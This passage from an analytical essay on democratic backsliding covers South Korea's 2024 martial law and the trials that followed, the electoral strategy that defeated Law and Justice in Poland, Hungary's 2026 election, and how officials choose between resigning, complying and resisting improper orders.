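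Poor planning could have produced the same delays. Yoon announced martial law about an hour and a half before the first helicopters landed, which gave lawmakers a head start. The military never took control of the broadcasters. Soldiers had a list of 14 or 15 people to find, including the speaker and the leaders of both main parties, but arrested none of them. Yet a special counsel, an independent prosecutor who investigated the case, concluded that planning began as early as October 2023.

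The cabinet meeting, which by some accounts lasted only five minutes, is also disputed. Prosecutors alleged that Yoon first called just six ministers and summoned others late in the evening to reach a quorum. They charged him with perjury for testifying that he had planned a meeting all along. The courts acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in November 2026, ruling that suspicion was not enough to convict, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

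The operation may have been badly planned partly because Yoon expected reluctance. A president who doubts that his officials will obey has to hide his plans from most of them, and people who learn of an operation at the last minute tend to carry it out badly. If so, the expectation that soldiers would disobey helped Yoon's opponents before any soldier did.

### Impeachment and the trials

The cross-party unity of that night did not last. Impeaching a president takes two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes, so the opposition needed at least eight votes from Yoon's party. On December 7 most of the party walked out, and the motion failed. A week later impeachment passed by 204 votes to 85, with 12 of the party's lawmakers in favor, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment*. Those 12 were one in nine of the party's lawmakers, even though soldiers had just stormed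 the Assembly with orders to find their party leader. The party could vote to end martial law and still keep the presidency, but impeachment would probably hand it to their rivals.

Yoon's removal was also uncertain. The Constitutional Court needs six votes to remove a president, and only six of its nine seats were filled when the case arrived, so a single judge could have returned him to office. While the case was pending, his security forces resisted his arrest, and hundreds of his supporters broke into a Seoul court looking for the judge who had extended his detention. Two more judges joined the Constitutional Court before it ruled against him, 8 to 0, on April 4, 2025. His liberal rival, Lee Jae Myung, won the election that June.

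The table shows where the main criminal cases stood on December 5, 2026.

| Charge against Yoon | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due January 26, 2027 |
| Violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years in prison | Final since July 2026 |
| Ordering the drone flights | 23 years in prison, reduced from 30 | Appeal court ruled on December 4, 2026 |
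| Perjury about the cabinet meeting | Acquittal | Final since November 2026 |

In the insurrection case, the trial court found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyze the Assembly and arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Prosecutors want the appeal court to replace his life sentence with the death penalty. Yoon still says he acted within his rights to alert the public to a crisis, as *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (Yoon Min-sik, 2026) reports. In the drone case, the appeal court shortened his sentence after deciding that the crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual damage to the country's military interests, but it still called the operation highly reprehensible.

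Lawmakers briefly agreed at 1:01 a.m., but after two years of court rulings his party remains divided over what he did. IANS's *South Korea* (2026) reports that on the second anniversary, the party's floor leader called martial law tragic and some members apologized, but the party's leadership skipped the official ceremony and made no public apology.

### Did it fail because it was abrupt?

Yoon's attempt fits the theory that people can coordinate against a sudden, flagrant breach more easily than against small steps, but other presidents have acted just as abruptly and succeeded. Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's Congress in April 1992, and Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in July 2021. Both announced the move on television and had soldiers close the legislature's building.

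| | South Korea, 2024 | Peru, 1992 | Tunisia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Political deadlock | Guerrilla war and economic crisis | Pandemic and economic crisis |
| Public reaction | Crowds protested at the Assembly | Polls showed broad approval | Crowds celebrated |
| Soldiers | Failed to stop lawmakers from meeting | Kept lawmakers out | Kept lawmakers out |
| Lawmakers' response | Voted within three hours | Met elsewhere and swore in a rival president | Voted online eight months later |
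| Result | President gave way | President stayed in power | President dissolved parliament |

An abrupt self-coup can therefore still succeed. A public announcement lets everyone know what the president has done, but it does not make them oppose it. Many Peruvians and Tunisians welcomed the self-coups in their countries because they were tired of their legislatures and wanted someone to deal with a crisis.

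Peru's and Tunisia's legislators voted to reverse their presidents' actions but failed. By then, soldiers had been following the presidents' orders for days or months. South Korea's legislators succeeded, voting while it was still unclear whom soldiers would obey. Speed may have mattered as much as the constitutional rule, but public support and the army's loyalty also differed, so this comparison is not enough to establish that. All three presidents faced legislatures they did not control, so a hostile majority does not explain why only Yoon failed.

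Three cases cannot separate this many possible causes, especially when all three are famous. Goldsmith's list of 147 self-coups would be a better place to start, but researchers would also need to know how popular each leader was and what soldiers did in the first few hours.

Yoon probably could not have succeeded by moving slowly either. Erdoğan and Chávez changed their courts with the help of legislative majorities, which Yoon did not have. This also limits what other countries can learn from Article 77. It worked against a president whose opponents held most of the seats, but a leader who controls the legislature has little reason to fear that it will vote to end martial law.

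## How did Poland's opposition defeat Law and Justice in 2023?

Unlike South Korea's president, who faced a hostile legislature, Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 and could pass ordinary laws on its own. Over eight years it took control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews laws, and put loyalists in charge of the public broadcaster and much of the prosecution service. It also let politicians choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Somer and McCoy report that Poland's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.78 to 0.42. Protests delayed some of these changes, but the party kept its majority and could try again. After large demonstrations in July 2017, President Andrzej Duda vetoed two bills on the courts, then signed revised versions in December. In October 2020 the Tribunal outlawed nearly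 all abortions, which led to some of the largest protests since the end of communism. The government delayed the ruling for three months, then put it into effect.

### Three lists and a pact

The two chambers of Poland's parliament have different electoral rules, so the opposition parties coordinated differently in each. The 100 senators come from single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins. If Law and Justice has 40 percent in a district and two opposition candidates have 30 percent each, Law and Justice wins the seat. In 2019 the main opposition parties agreed not to run against each other for the Senate and won a narrow majority, even though Law and Justice kept the lower house. They renewed this pact in 2023, with one agreed candidate per district, and won 66 Senate seats.

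The lower house, the Sejm, chooses the government. Its 460 members come from 41 districts, each of which divides its seats among party lists roughly in proportion to their votes. The opposition ran three lists for the Sejm. The largest was Civic Coalition, led by the former prime minister Donald Tusk. Third Way combined an old agrarian party with Poland 2050, a new centrist party founded by the television presenter Szymon Hołownia. The third list was the Left. Tusk had pressed for a single list, but Third Way's leaders thought they could reach moderate and conservative voters who would never support one headed by him.

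Law and Justice came first on October 15, 2023, but the three opposition lists together won 248 seats, 17 more than they needed for a majority.

| List | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice | 35.4% | 194 |
| Civic Coalition | 30.7% | 157 |
| Third Way | 14.4% | 65 |
| The Left | 8.6% | 26 |
| Confederation (far right) | 7.2% | 18 |

### What separate lists cost, and what they risked

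The Sejm's method of dividing seats favors large lists. In effect it rounds each list's seats down in every district, so a list loses about half a seat per district. The leftover seats then go to all the lists in proportion to their votes. This gives a simple estimate of a list's total:

seats ≈ *p*(460 + 41*n*/2) − 41/2,

where *n* is the number of lists that qualify for seats and *p* is the list's share of the votes cast for those lists. For 2023 the formula gives the three opposition lists 252 seats, close to the real figure. A single list with all their votes would have won about 270. Running separately therefore cost the opposition some 18 seats, if every one of its voters would also have supported a joint list.

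Some of the three lists' voters would probably not have voted for a joint list. According to the formula, it would have won fewer seats than the separate lists if more than about 13 percent of those voters had stayed home, or if more than about 6 percent had switched to Law and Justice or Confederation. Nobody knows how many would have. But an alliance ranging from Catholic farmers to the secular left could easily have lost that many, so running separately was a reasonable choice.

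The main danger was the threshold for entering parliament. A party needs 5 percent of the national vote to win any seats, and a coalition of parties needs 8 percent. In 2015 an alliance of left-wing parties got 7.6 percent and won nothing. Lists below the threshold took about a sixth of all votes that year, which let Law and Justice win a majority of 235 seats with 37.6 percent. Third Way had registered as a coalition, so it needed 8 percent, and it was polling at around 10 percent in September 2023.

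The next table shows the estimated result if Third Way had won no seats and the other lists had kept their actual votes.

| List | Estimate for the actual vote | Estimate without Third Way |
|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice | 186 | 214 |
| Civic Coalition | 159 | 183 |
| Third Way | 64 | 0 |
| The Left | 30 | 36 |
| Confederation | 21 | 27 |

Civic Coalition and the Left would have had 219 seats, 12 short of a majority. Confederation, which had campaigned against both camps, would have held the balance of power. If Third Way had instead kept just under 8 percent of the vote and the rest of its voters had moved to Civic Coalition, Civic Coalition and the Left would have had about 240 seats. Even that majority is doubtful, because the formula underestimates Law and Justice by eight seats. This is probably because turnout was lower in the party's rural strongholds, so each seat there took fewer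 votes.

Separate lists were not enough to win, however. The opposition also ran three main lists in 2019 and got 48.5 percent of the vote to Law and Justice's 43.6, but Law and Justice won 235 seats and the three lists won 213. The opposition needed the additional votes it received in 2023 to defeat Law and Justice.

### Marches and turnout

In May 2023 Duda signed a law creating a commission that could bar politicians from public office if it decided they had acted under Russian influence. Many people saw it as a way to keep Tusk from running. Tusk had already called a march in Warsaw for June 4, and after the law passed, Third Way's leaders joined it. City officials estimated the crowd at half a million. On October 1, two weeks before the election, Tusk led a second march, which the city estimated at a million people and the police at 100,000.

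Supporters who think an election is hopeless may not vote, but a huge crowd can show them that many others share their views. Somer and McCoy describe a division of labor in which activists held protests about particular issues for years and turned to defending democracy before elections. They often avoided telling people which party to support. The opposition parties quarreled less after 2019, and Civic Coalition accepted much of Law and Justice's popular social spending. Civic groups also ran campaigns to get women and young people to vote.

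Turnout rose from 61.7 percent in 2019 to 74.4 percent in 2023, the highest in any parliamentary election since the end of communism. Exit polls suggest it rose from 46 to 69 percent among people under 30. Law and Justice's vote fell only from 8.05 million to 7.64 million, while the combined vote for the three opposition lists rose from 8.96 million to 11.6 million. Even if Law and Justice had kept every vote it won in 2019, its share would have dropped to about 37 percent.

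The opposition seems to have won mainly by bringing out people who had not voted before, which fits Jacob's finding that Polish voters rarely abandon their own side over a violation of democratic norms. The totals could still hide some switching between sides. It is also hard to say how much the marches and campaigns contributed, because a close and bitterly polarized election would have raised turnout anyway, and the government had itself added polling stations in small villages, where it expected to do well.

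### Hungary's united list and the party that refused to join one

Hungary's opposition had good reason to run a single list in April 2022. Voters there elect 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-member districts, the system Poland uses for its Senate. Six parties, from the Socialists to the formerly far-right Jobbik, agreed on one candidate per district and one national list. They won 34 percent of the list vote, while Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 54 percent and more than two-thirds of the seats.

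Fidesz won 54 percent in 2022, enough to beat almost any arrangement of opposition lists. But the opposition alliance does seem to have lost voters, since its member parties had won about 46 percent when they ran separately in 2018. Not all of this loss reflects dislike of the alliance, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine six weeks before the 2022 vote also helped Orbán. A joint list in Poland could not have won if it had lost anywhere near that share of the vote.

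The next challenger, Péter Magyar, refused all alliances. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that their president had pardoned a man convicted in a child sexual abuse case. The president resigned, and the former justice minister, who had approved the pardon, left parliament. Magyar, her ex-husband, had held posts under Orbán without belonging to the inner circle. He denounced the government in a YouTube interview, led a rally of about 30,000 people within weeks, and soon took over a small party called Tisza.

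*How Opposition Strategies Interact under Electoral Autocracy* (Ishikawa 2026) traces how Tisza became Orbán's main rival. Fidesz called all its opponents left-wing, including Tisza's leader, Magyar, but the label did not fit a conservative whom Fidesz itself had appointed to public jobs. Magyar recruited neither former Fidesz politicians nor established opposition figures. He spent months touring small towns, where earlier oppositions had been weak, while supporters formed a loose network of local groups. As Tisza rose in the polls, several other parties decided not to run in 2026. Some wanted to avoid splitting the vote, while the Socialists said they lacked candidates and volunteers.

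In April 2026 Tisza defeated Fidesz. Most districts had one serious opposition challenger without a negotiated pact, because voters had first gathered around Magyar, who became what Schelling called a focal point, and many of the other parties then stepped aside. Ishikawa finished the article before the vote, so it explains Tisza's rise better than its victory. Hungary had also suffered some of the highest inflation in the European Union, and the pardon scandal gave Magyar an opportunity that no strategy could have created.

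Benaidja and Bakchiche (2026), in *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?*, think the main difference between Hungary and Poland was constitutional. Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, enough to replace Hungary's constitution and rewrite the electoral system. Law and Justice never had the votes to amend Poland's constitution. They argue that once a government has restructured political competition in this way, it is extremely hard for voters to reverse the damage through ordinary elections.

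Orbán's defeat counts against a strong version of that claim. Benaidja and Bakchiche reply that his constitution, judges and electoral rules outlast him, and that a successor needs two-thirds of the seats to replace them. This is a fair point about restoring institutions, but it doesn't show that such a government is hard to vote out.

### Was it the opposition or the government's mistakes?

The abortion ruling is one rival explanation for the Polish result. Support for Law and Justice fell by about ten points in polls in autumn 2020 and never returned to its 2019 level, and the ruling could help explain why so many young people voted in 2023. But the election came three years after the ruling, and turnout rose among men as well as women.

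Inflation and voter fatigue are other possible explanations. Inflation passed 18 percent in February 2023 but had fallen to about 8 percent by September. Law and Justice had governed for eight years, and no Polish party has ever stayed in government for a third consecutive term. If these were the main causes, many of the party's own voters would probably have left, but its vote total fell by only 5 percent. Inflation and fatigue may still have motivated people who had not voted before.

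*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) offers a broader explanation by comparing five democracies that survived an attack by their own elected leaders with similar ones that broke down. Leaders in both groups used much the same tactics, usually against the media, civil society and the courts. In the democracies that survived, leaders lost their positions because they made serious errors. Leaders who succeeded mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage, often by appealing to ethnic identity.

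The five survivors are India in the 1970s, Bulgaria, Ecuador, South Korea before 2015, and Slovenia, so Poland is not among them. Williamson and colleagues matched each with a country whose erosion began at about the same time and from a similar level of democracy. They paired Ecuador with Turkey, and both South Korea and Slovenia with Hungary. They had few survivors to choose from. Their dataset, which ends in 2022, had ten episodes in which democracy survived and 65 in which it broke down, before they removed coups and other cases that did not fit.

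Law and Justice made mistakes of this kind. The commission on Russian influence gave the opposition a reason to march together. In September 2023, while the party was campaigning against migration, a scandal broke over allegations that officials had helped sell visas to migrants. The government also held a referendum on election day with questions worded to embarrass Tusk. So many voters refused the referendum ballot that turnout was only 41 percent, too low for the result to be binding.

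However, errors are easy to find once a leader has lost. The abortion ruling would look less like a blunder if Law and Justice had won the 37 more seats it needed for a majority. Five cases also cannot show how often leaders make similar errors and stay in power. The Polish evidence is consistent with a more modest version of the argument, in which the government's errors gave people reasons to vote against it and the opposition turned those votes into seats. Independent media and local governments had also kept elections competitive enough for the opposition to win.

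### Governing without the president or the courts

Tusk became prime minister in December 2023 after a peaceful transfer of power. His coalition had won 248 seats in the Sejm, enough to pass laws but not to override a presidential veto, which takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone attends. The president was still Duda, an ally of Law and Justice. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, won the election to succeed him with 50.9 percent of the vote.

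Nawrocki had vetoed 48 laws by October 2026, 37 of them in his first year, according to Garsztecki's *Polen ein Jahr vor den Parlamentswahlen 2027* (2026). Most earlier presidents had barely reached five vetoes in their first year. A veto at the end of November kept the near-total abortion ban in place, according to The Irish Times' *Polish president preserves near-total abortion ban after veto of Bills* (2026).

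Nawrocki also vetoed a bill to settle the status of about 3,000 judges. The judicial council nominated these judges after Law and Justice remade it, and Poland's Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights both found that the new council was not independent. Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) reports that he said the bill would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's power to appoint them. The dispute affects many ordinary people because the bill also covered the rulings these judges had issued.

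Somer and McCoy describe the government's position as a "post-illiberal trilemma." It wants to restore democratic institutions quickly and effectively without taking legally dubious steps, but its opponents can block the lawful route. It has wavered between restraint and measures "on the edge of illegality." In December 2023, for example, it replaced the heads of public television and radio under company law, bypassing the media council that Law and Justice had created. Some human rights lawyers who had opposed Law and Justice also objected. Tusk answered in September 2024 that democracy has to defend itself, and that the government would sometimes act in ways some lawyers consider not fully lawful.

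The sharpest dispute is over the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2026 the Sejm elected new judges to it, but Nawrocki refused to receive the oaths of several of them. They took their oaths in parliament instead, and the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them hear cases. On October 30 the new judges entered the building, and one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski for obstructing the court's work. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski 2026) calls the oath largely ceremonial. Duda had used the same tactic in 2015, when he refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected.

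Four days later eight judges, all elected by the governing majority that year, held a general assembly while riot police guarded the building. The assembly normally needs ten of the fifteen judges, but those present decided that eight were enough. Święczkowski and Nawrocki called the takeover a "coup d'état," according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026).

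In Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski points out that the rule Korwin-Piotrowska relied on lets only the justice minister suspend the head of an ordinary court. He argues that lawmakers deliberately kept this power from other judges, who might gain from using it, and that the rule cannot apply to the Tribunal at all because the minister does not supervise it. Lawyers disagree about this, and a former president of the Tribunal saw possible grounds for the suspension.

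Tusk replied that the Sejm had lawfully elected the judges and that Nawrocki was the one seeking a forceful confrontation, according to Euronews' *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis* (2026). Korwin-Piotrowska said that Święczkowski's Tribunal had decided no constitutional complaints from citizens in 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych. Korwin-Piotrowska* (2026). These are good reasons to let the new judges work, but they are weaker as a defense of the suspension, because lawfully elected judges can still lack the power to remove their chief.

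On November 26 a disciplinary panel of three Tribunal judges suspended Święczkowski for another twelve months. Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued two of the three were not judges because they had never taken the oath before the president. The panel's authority to settle the dispute therefore depended on the disputed question of who counts as a judge. A court can help citizens agree on what counts as a violation only if they agree on who its judges are, and Poland's two camps no longer agree on that.

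Poland votes again in the autumn of 2027, and Garsztecki considers the government's reelection highly uncertain. The case for separate lists has weakened because Third Way split up in 2025. A poll in late November 2026 suggested that the right would win a majority if the governing parties ran separately, but that a joint list would get 41.6 percent of the vote and 241 seats, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tak mógłby wyglądać nowy Sejm. Te sondaże pokazują zupełnie inny układ* (2026). That estimate assumes the parties on the right don't form a joint list too.

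## Should officials resign, comply or resist from within?

Leaders who weaken democratic checks need officials to do much of the work. Law and Justice relied on prosecutors and administrators to carry out its changes, and Tusk's government needs officials to help reverse them. An official who thinks an order is wrong may be able to stop it, delay it or tell the public about it, often at some risk to their career.

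### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization declines, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Kucinskas and Zylan explain in *Civil servant exodus* that loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and readier to speak up. Studies of government often use "loyalty" more narrowly to mean carrying out an order faithfully despite doubts, which is more clearly called "compliance."

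Officials can also stay and quietly work against an order. In *The New Guerrilla Government*, O'Leary (2017) calls it "guerrilla government" when public servants work against their superiors' wishes. The methods she has collected include stalling, leaking, letting a superior's mistake stand, and ghostwriting letters for sympathetic interest groups. The South Korean soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly in 2024 may have been resisting in a similar way.

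| Option | Cost to the official | What it signals to others | Effect on the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Loss of salary and influence | Little if the official leaves quietly, a good deal if they say why | Loses experience, and may gain a loyalist |
| Voice | Risk of demotion, isolation or dismissal | Superiors learn of the objection, but the public usually doesn't | May correct a mistake, and leaves the decision with superiors |
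| Compliance | Little at first, but possible guilt or legal trouble later | The order looks routine | Keeps working, for good or ill |
| Covert resistance | Dismissal or prosecution if caught | Nothing unless someone exposes it, and then suspicion of all officials | May block the order, but superiors lose control and trust |

An official can also refuse openly without resigning. Superiors then have to back down, find someone else to do the job or fire the official.

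### How resigning can help the leader

Suppose a ten-person office receives two objectionable orders a year apart, and each takes seven people to carry out. Three members object to the first order so strongly that they consider resigning. The second order is worse, and five people, including those three, would refuse to carry it out. The other seven are willing to carry out the first order, so it goes ahead whether the three resign or stay. But the three's choice determines whether the second order is carried out.

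| What the three do about the first order | Staff when the second order arrives | Willing to carry it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign, and loyalists replace them | 10 | 8 | Order goes ahead |
| Resign, and nobody replaces them | 7 | 5 | Office can't carry it out |
| Object, but stay | 10 | 5 | Office can't carry it out |

When officials resign over an order, the office becomes more compliant without the leader having to fire anyone, because the people who resign are also the most likely to refuse the next order. Resigning helps the leader less if he or she can't find qualified replacements, though this matters less if software can do the work. The harm can also outlast the leader. Kucinskas and Zylan cite a review of almost 100 studies, which concluded that governments that hire for education and experience instead of politics are less corrupt and more efficient.

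The case for staying is weaker than the table suggests. The three may have to help carry out the first order to keep their jobs until the second arrives. They then share the blame for the first, which may make it harder to refuse later. Others may also find their objections less convincing, as Dutch participants did in van Lit's experiment when a politician who had supported earlier restrictions objected to later ones.

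Officials can use the same reasoning to stay through every order, since a worse one might always be coming. If the leader splits the second order into steps, each of which only three people would refuse, the office carries out all of them. Salami tactics can therefore work on officials as well as citizens.

### When resignations become public

When several officials resign together and explain why, they can show the public that something unusual has happened. Most people never hear about an instruction to a prosecutor, and those who do may not know whether it is unusual. If the prosecutor and several colleagues resign over it, the instruction becomes news, and many people learn of it at about the same time.

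Joint resignations are also stronger evidence of serious abuse than a single one. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an order is a serious abuse, and that an official would have a 30 percent chance of resigning over an abuse but a 10 percent chance of resigning over a merely disagreeable order. Each resignation then triples the odds that the order is an abuse. If only one official received the order and resigns, people's estimate should rise from 10 to 25 percent. If three received it and all resign, the estimate should rise to 75 percent.

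This calculation assumes that the three officials decided independently. If they all belong to the opposition, or one persuaded the others to resign, their resignations are weaker evidence. But officials usually give up more by resigning than opposition politicians do by raising an alarm, so people have more reason to believe the officials.

Sometimes the threat of mass resignation is enough to stop a leader's plan. In January 2021, Trump considered appointing an acting attorney general who wanted to use the Justice Department to challenge Trump's election defeat in Georgia. Senior officials told him that the department's leadership would resign together, and he dropped the idea.

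### October 1973

In 1973 Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, demanded recordings of President Richard Nixon's conversations. On Saturday, October 20, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening.

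Cox was still fired, but the resignations caused a public uproar. Telegrams flooded into Washington, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Within three days, Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings Cox had demanded. Less than two weeks after the firing, the administration named a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who later won a Supreme Court ruling for more recordings. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

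Bork had considered resigning too, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus encouraged him to stay so that the department would still have leadership. They evidently saw a case for some officials resigning and others complying.

### February 2025

On February 10, 2025, the acting deputy attorney general, Emil Bove, told the acting US attorney in Manhattan, Danielle Sassoon, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove argued that the case looked politically motivated and kept Adams from helping the federal government with immigration enforcement. The dismissal would be "without prejudice," so prosecutors could bring the charges again.

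Before resigning, Sassoon objected in a letter to the attorney general, explaining why she could not defend the dismissal in good faith (Sassoon, 2025, *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*). She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if the attorney general would neither meet her nor reconsider. She also wrote that Adams's lawyers had proposed "what amounted to a quid pro quo," which they denied. She had worked for Antonin Scalia, a conservative Supreme Court justice, so it was hard to dismiss her as a partisan opponent of Trump.

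The next day, Bove accepted her resignation, put two of her prosecutors on leave while the department investigated them, and moved the case to Washington (Bove 2025, *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney*). Five lawyers there resigned the same day. Hagan Scotten, one of the two prosecutors on leave, resigned soon afterward. According to news reports cited by the judge in the case, Bove gave the department's remaining public corruption prosecutors an hour to decide who would file the motion, and one agreed to do so.

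The seven who resigned could not block the order because, unlike the orders in the ten-person office, it needed only one willing lawyer. Nixon also needed only one official to fire Cox. Officials can stop an order like this only if everyone refuses, so resignations have to work mainly by influencing people outside the department.

In 2025, the outside audience included the judge who had to approve the dismissal. In *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, Ho (2025) dismissed the charges permanently that April, so the government could no longer use them as leverage over Adams. He wrote that everything about the case "smacks of a bargain" and found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted improperly. But he concluded that a court cannot force the Justice Department to prosecute anyone.

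The resignations probably helped produce this outcome, because the letters gave the judge a detailed account of what had happened. But the resignations may not have been necessary, because Adams himself had asked for a permanent dismissal and the department did not oppose his request.

The resignations of 1973 achieved far more than those of 2025. In 1973 the order protected the president from an investigation of his own conduct, and the opposition controlled both houses of Congress. In 2025 the defendant was a mayor, and the president's party controlled Congress. This suggests that public resignations achieve the most when someone with power is willing to act on them, though two cases are not much evidence.

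### What officials say they would do, and what they do

*Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of civil servants in Brazil's federal government. The president at the time, Michel Temer, had taken office after a disputed impeachment and was facing bribery allegations. The researchers asked civil servants how they would react if managers insisted on a policy that the civil servants were convinced was against the public interest and could do significant harm. About 1,700 people answered all the main questions. The table shows how many said they would respond in each way often or almost always.

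| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24.4% |

The results support a selection problem. Among officials who would often quit, 79 percent would also often object, compared with 56 percent of the others. Those who would often quit were also almost four times as willing to sabotage a policy. Officials who were closely supervised or easy to dismiss were less willing to sabotage a policy, but Schuster and colleagues found no clear difference in their willingness to object or quit. Weaker job protection might therefore reduce covert resistance without reducing open objections.

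However, only 15 percent of the civil servants contacted responded to the survey, and it measured intentions, and people may be braver in a survey than at work. Interviews with US officials during Trump's first term found much less resistance. The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas interviewed 66 serving civil servants and contractors between 2017 and 2020, some of them more than once, and 11 people who had worked in contested parts of the government under earlier presidents. She told Grossmann, in *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, that only about five people had resisted openly. Few reported deliberately working slowly, because it conflicted with their professional culture.

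Small evasions were more common. Some officials stopped using the words "climate change" in project descriptions, though others said they changed their vocabulary for every new administration. A lawyer was one of the few who resisted openly. She refused to sign a document after someone had edited it to say the opposite of what she meant, and she felt able to speak up because a Republican appointee several levels above her was protecting her.

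About 80 percent of the interviewees felt a conflict between their own values, their professional standards and what political leaders expected, which Kucinskas and Zylan call a "loyalty trap." More than a quarter eventually left the government. If anything, the sample should overstate resistance, because none of the serving officials Kucinskas interviewed was a Republican and she recruited a few interviewees at protest marches. But people may hide sabotage from an interviewer.

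### Who has left the US government since 2025?

Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) counts 348,219 departures from the federal government in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. By September 2026 the workforce had shrunk by about 258,000 since Trump's second inauguration, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026), although some of the Defense Department's data were incomplete. About 141,000 people had agreed to resign or retire in return for several months' paid leave.

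These totals can't show how many people left in protest, since someone who objected to Trump's policies could also have wanted the paid leave. A better test is whether the people who left differed from those who stayed. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) uses quarterly Gallup surveys to compare federal employees with state and local employees. By the second quarter of 2025, job satisfaction among federal employees had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations relative to state and local employees. It fell sharply among Democrats and independents but hardly changed among Republicans. Yet Democrats and independents were no more likely than Republicans to leave federal employment.

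This is good evidence that the workforce as a whole did not quickly become more Republican, but weaker evidence against the selection problem. The test could miss people who stopped working or dropped out of the survey. Party also poorly predicts who would refuse an improper order, and an average over some two million people could hide large changes in the few offices that matter most.

Government lawyers are more likely than most employees to receive such orders. About one in five of those working for the government at the end of 2024 had left by March 2026, according to a New York Times analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some had objected to Trump's policies, but the figure also includes retirements, ordinary turnover and staff cuts.

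### Elected leaders and the law

Bove argued for obedience, telling Sassoon that officials do not uphold the Constitution by disobeying orders that carry out an elected president's policy. He pointed out that in 2022 a prosecutor from her office had filed a motion to help free the arms dealer Viktor Bout in a prisoner exchange, regardless of what anyone there thought of the deal.

The argument against officials resisting from within is serious. If officials choose which policies to carry out, voters can't tell whom to blame for the results, and they can't vote the officials out. Officials with bad motives could also obstruct elected leaders. In Poland, a general right to resist would protect Law and Justice's appointees from the government that replaced it.

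The case for refusal is that a leader's authority comes from the constitution and statutes, so winning an election does not entitle anyone to order a crime. If officials obeyed every order, a president could ignore court rulings without resistance from inside the state.

Many officials feel more than one obligation. The Blog of the APA (2025) draws on a list by the public administration scholar Dwight Waldo that includes duties to the Constitution, the law, one's profession, the public and one's family. Officials increasingly feel a duty to the president as well.

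### Unlawful or unwise, open or secret

Officials can reconcile these duties by refusing unlawful orders but carrying out unwise ones. A State Department official told Kucinskas and Zylan in 2018 that they had moral questions about the president's foreign policy but considered it their job to implement it. This rule works well when the law is clear, but less well for executive aggrandizement, in which leaders give each step a legal form.

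The Adams order was also hard to classify. The Justice Department has broad power to drop charges, but Ho thought one of the two reasons it gave in this case was a pretext. Sassoon's best argument was that she would have had to give a judge arguments she did not believe. That objection applied whether or not the department had the power to drop the case. An official can refuse to mislead a court without claiming a right to decide the policy.

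It also matters whether officials resist openly. Open refusal leaves the final decision with the elected leader, who can give the job to someone else and answer to voters for it. Sassoon's refusal delayed the motion by only a few days. Covert resistance takes the decision away from the leader and hides it from voters. Munro, in *Treason or Good Management?*, calls thwarting a toxic or incompetent leader "standard procedure" among experienced professionals. But the same officials decide that the leader is toxic, and Schuster and colleagues accept that sabotage can itself undermine democracy.

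Covert resistance can also hurt officials who take no part in it. In 2018 Miles Taylor, a Trump appointee, wrote anonymously in The New York Times that officials were working to thwart some of the president's impulses. Trump's allies used such resistance to argue that civil servants should be easier to fire, though Kucinskas thinks they greatly exaggerated how much of it there was. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order that weakened job protections for officials who influence policy.

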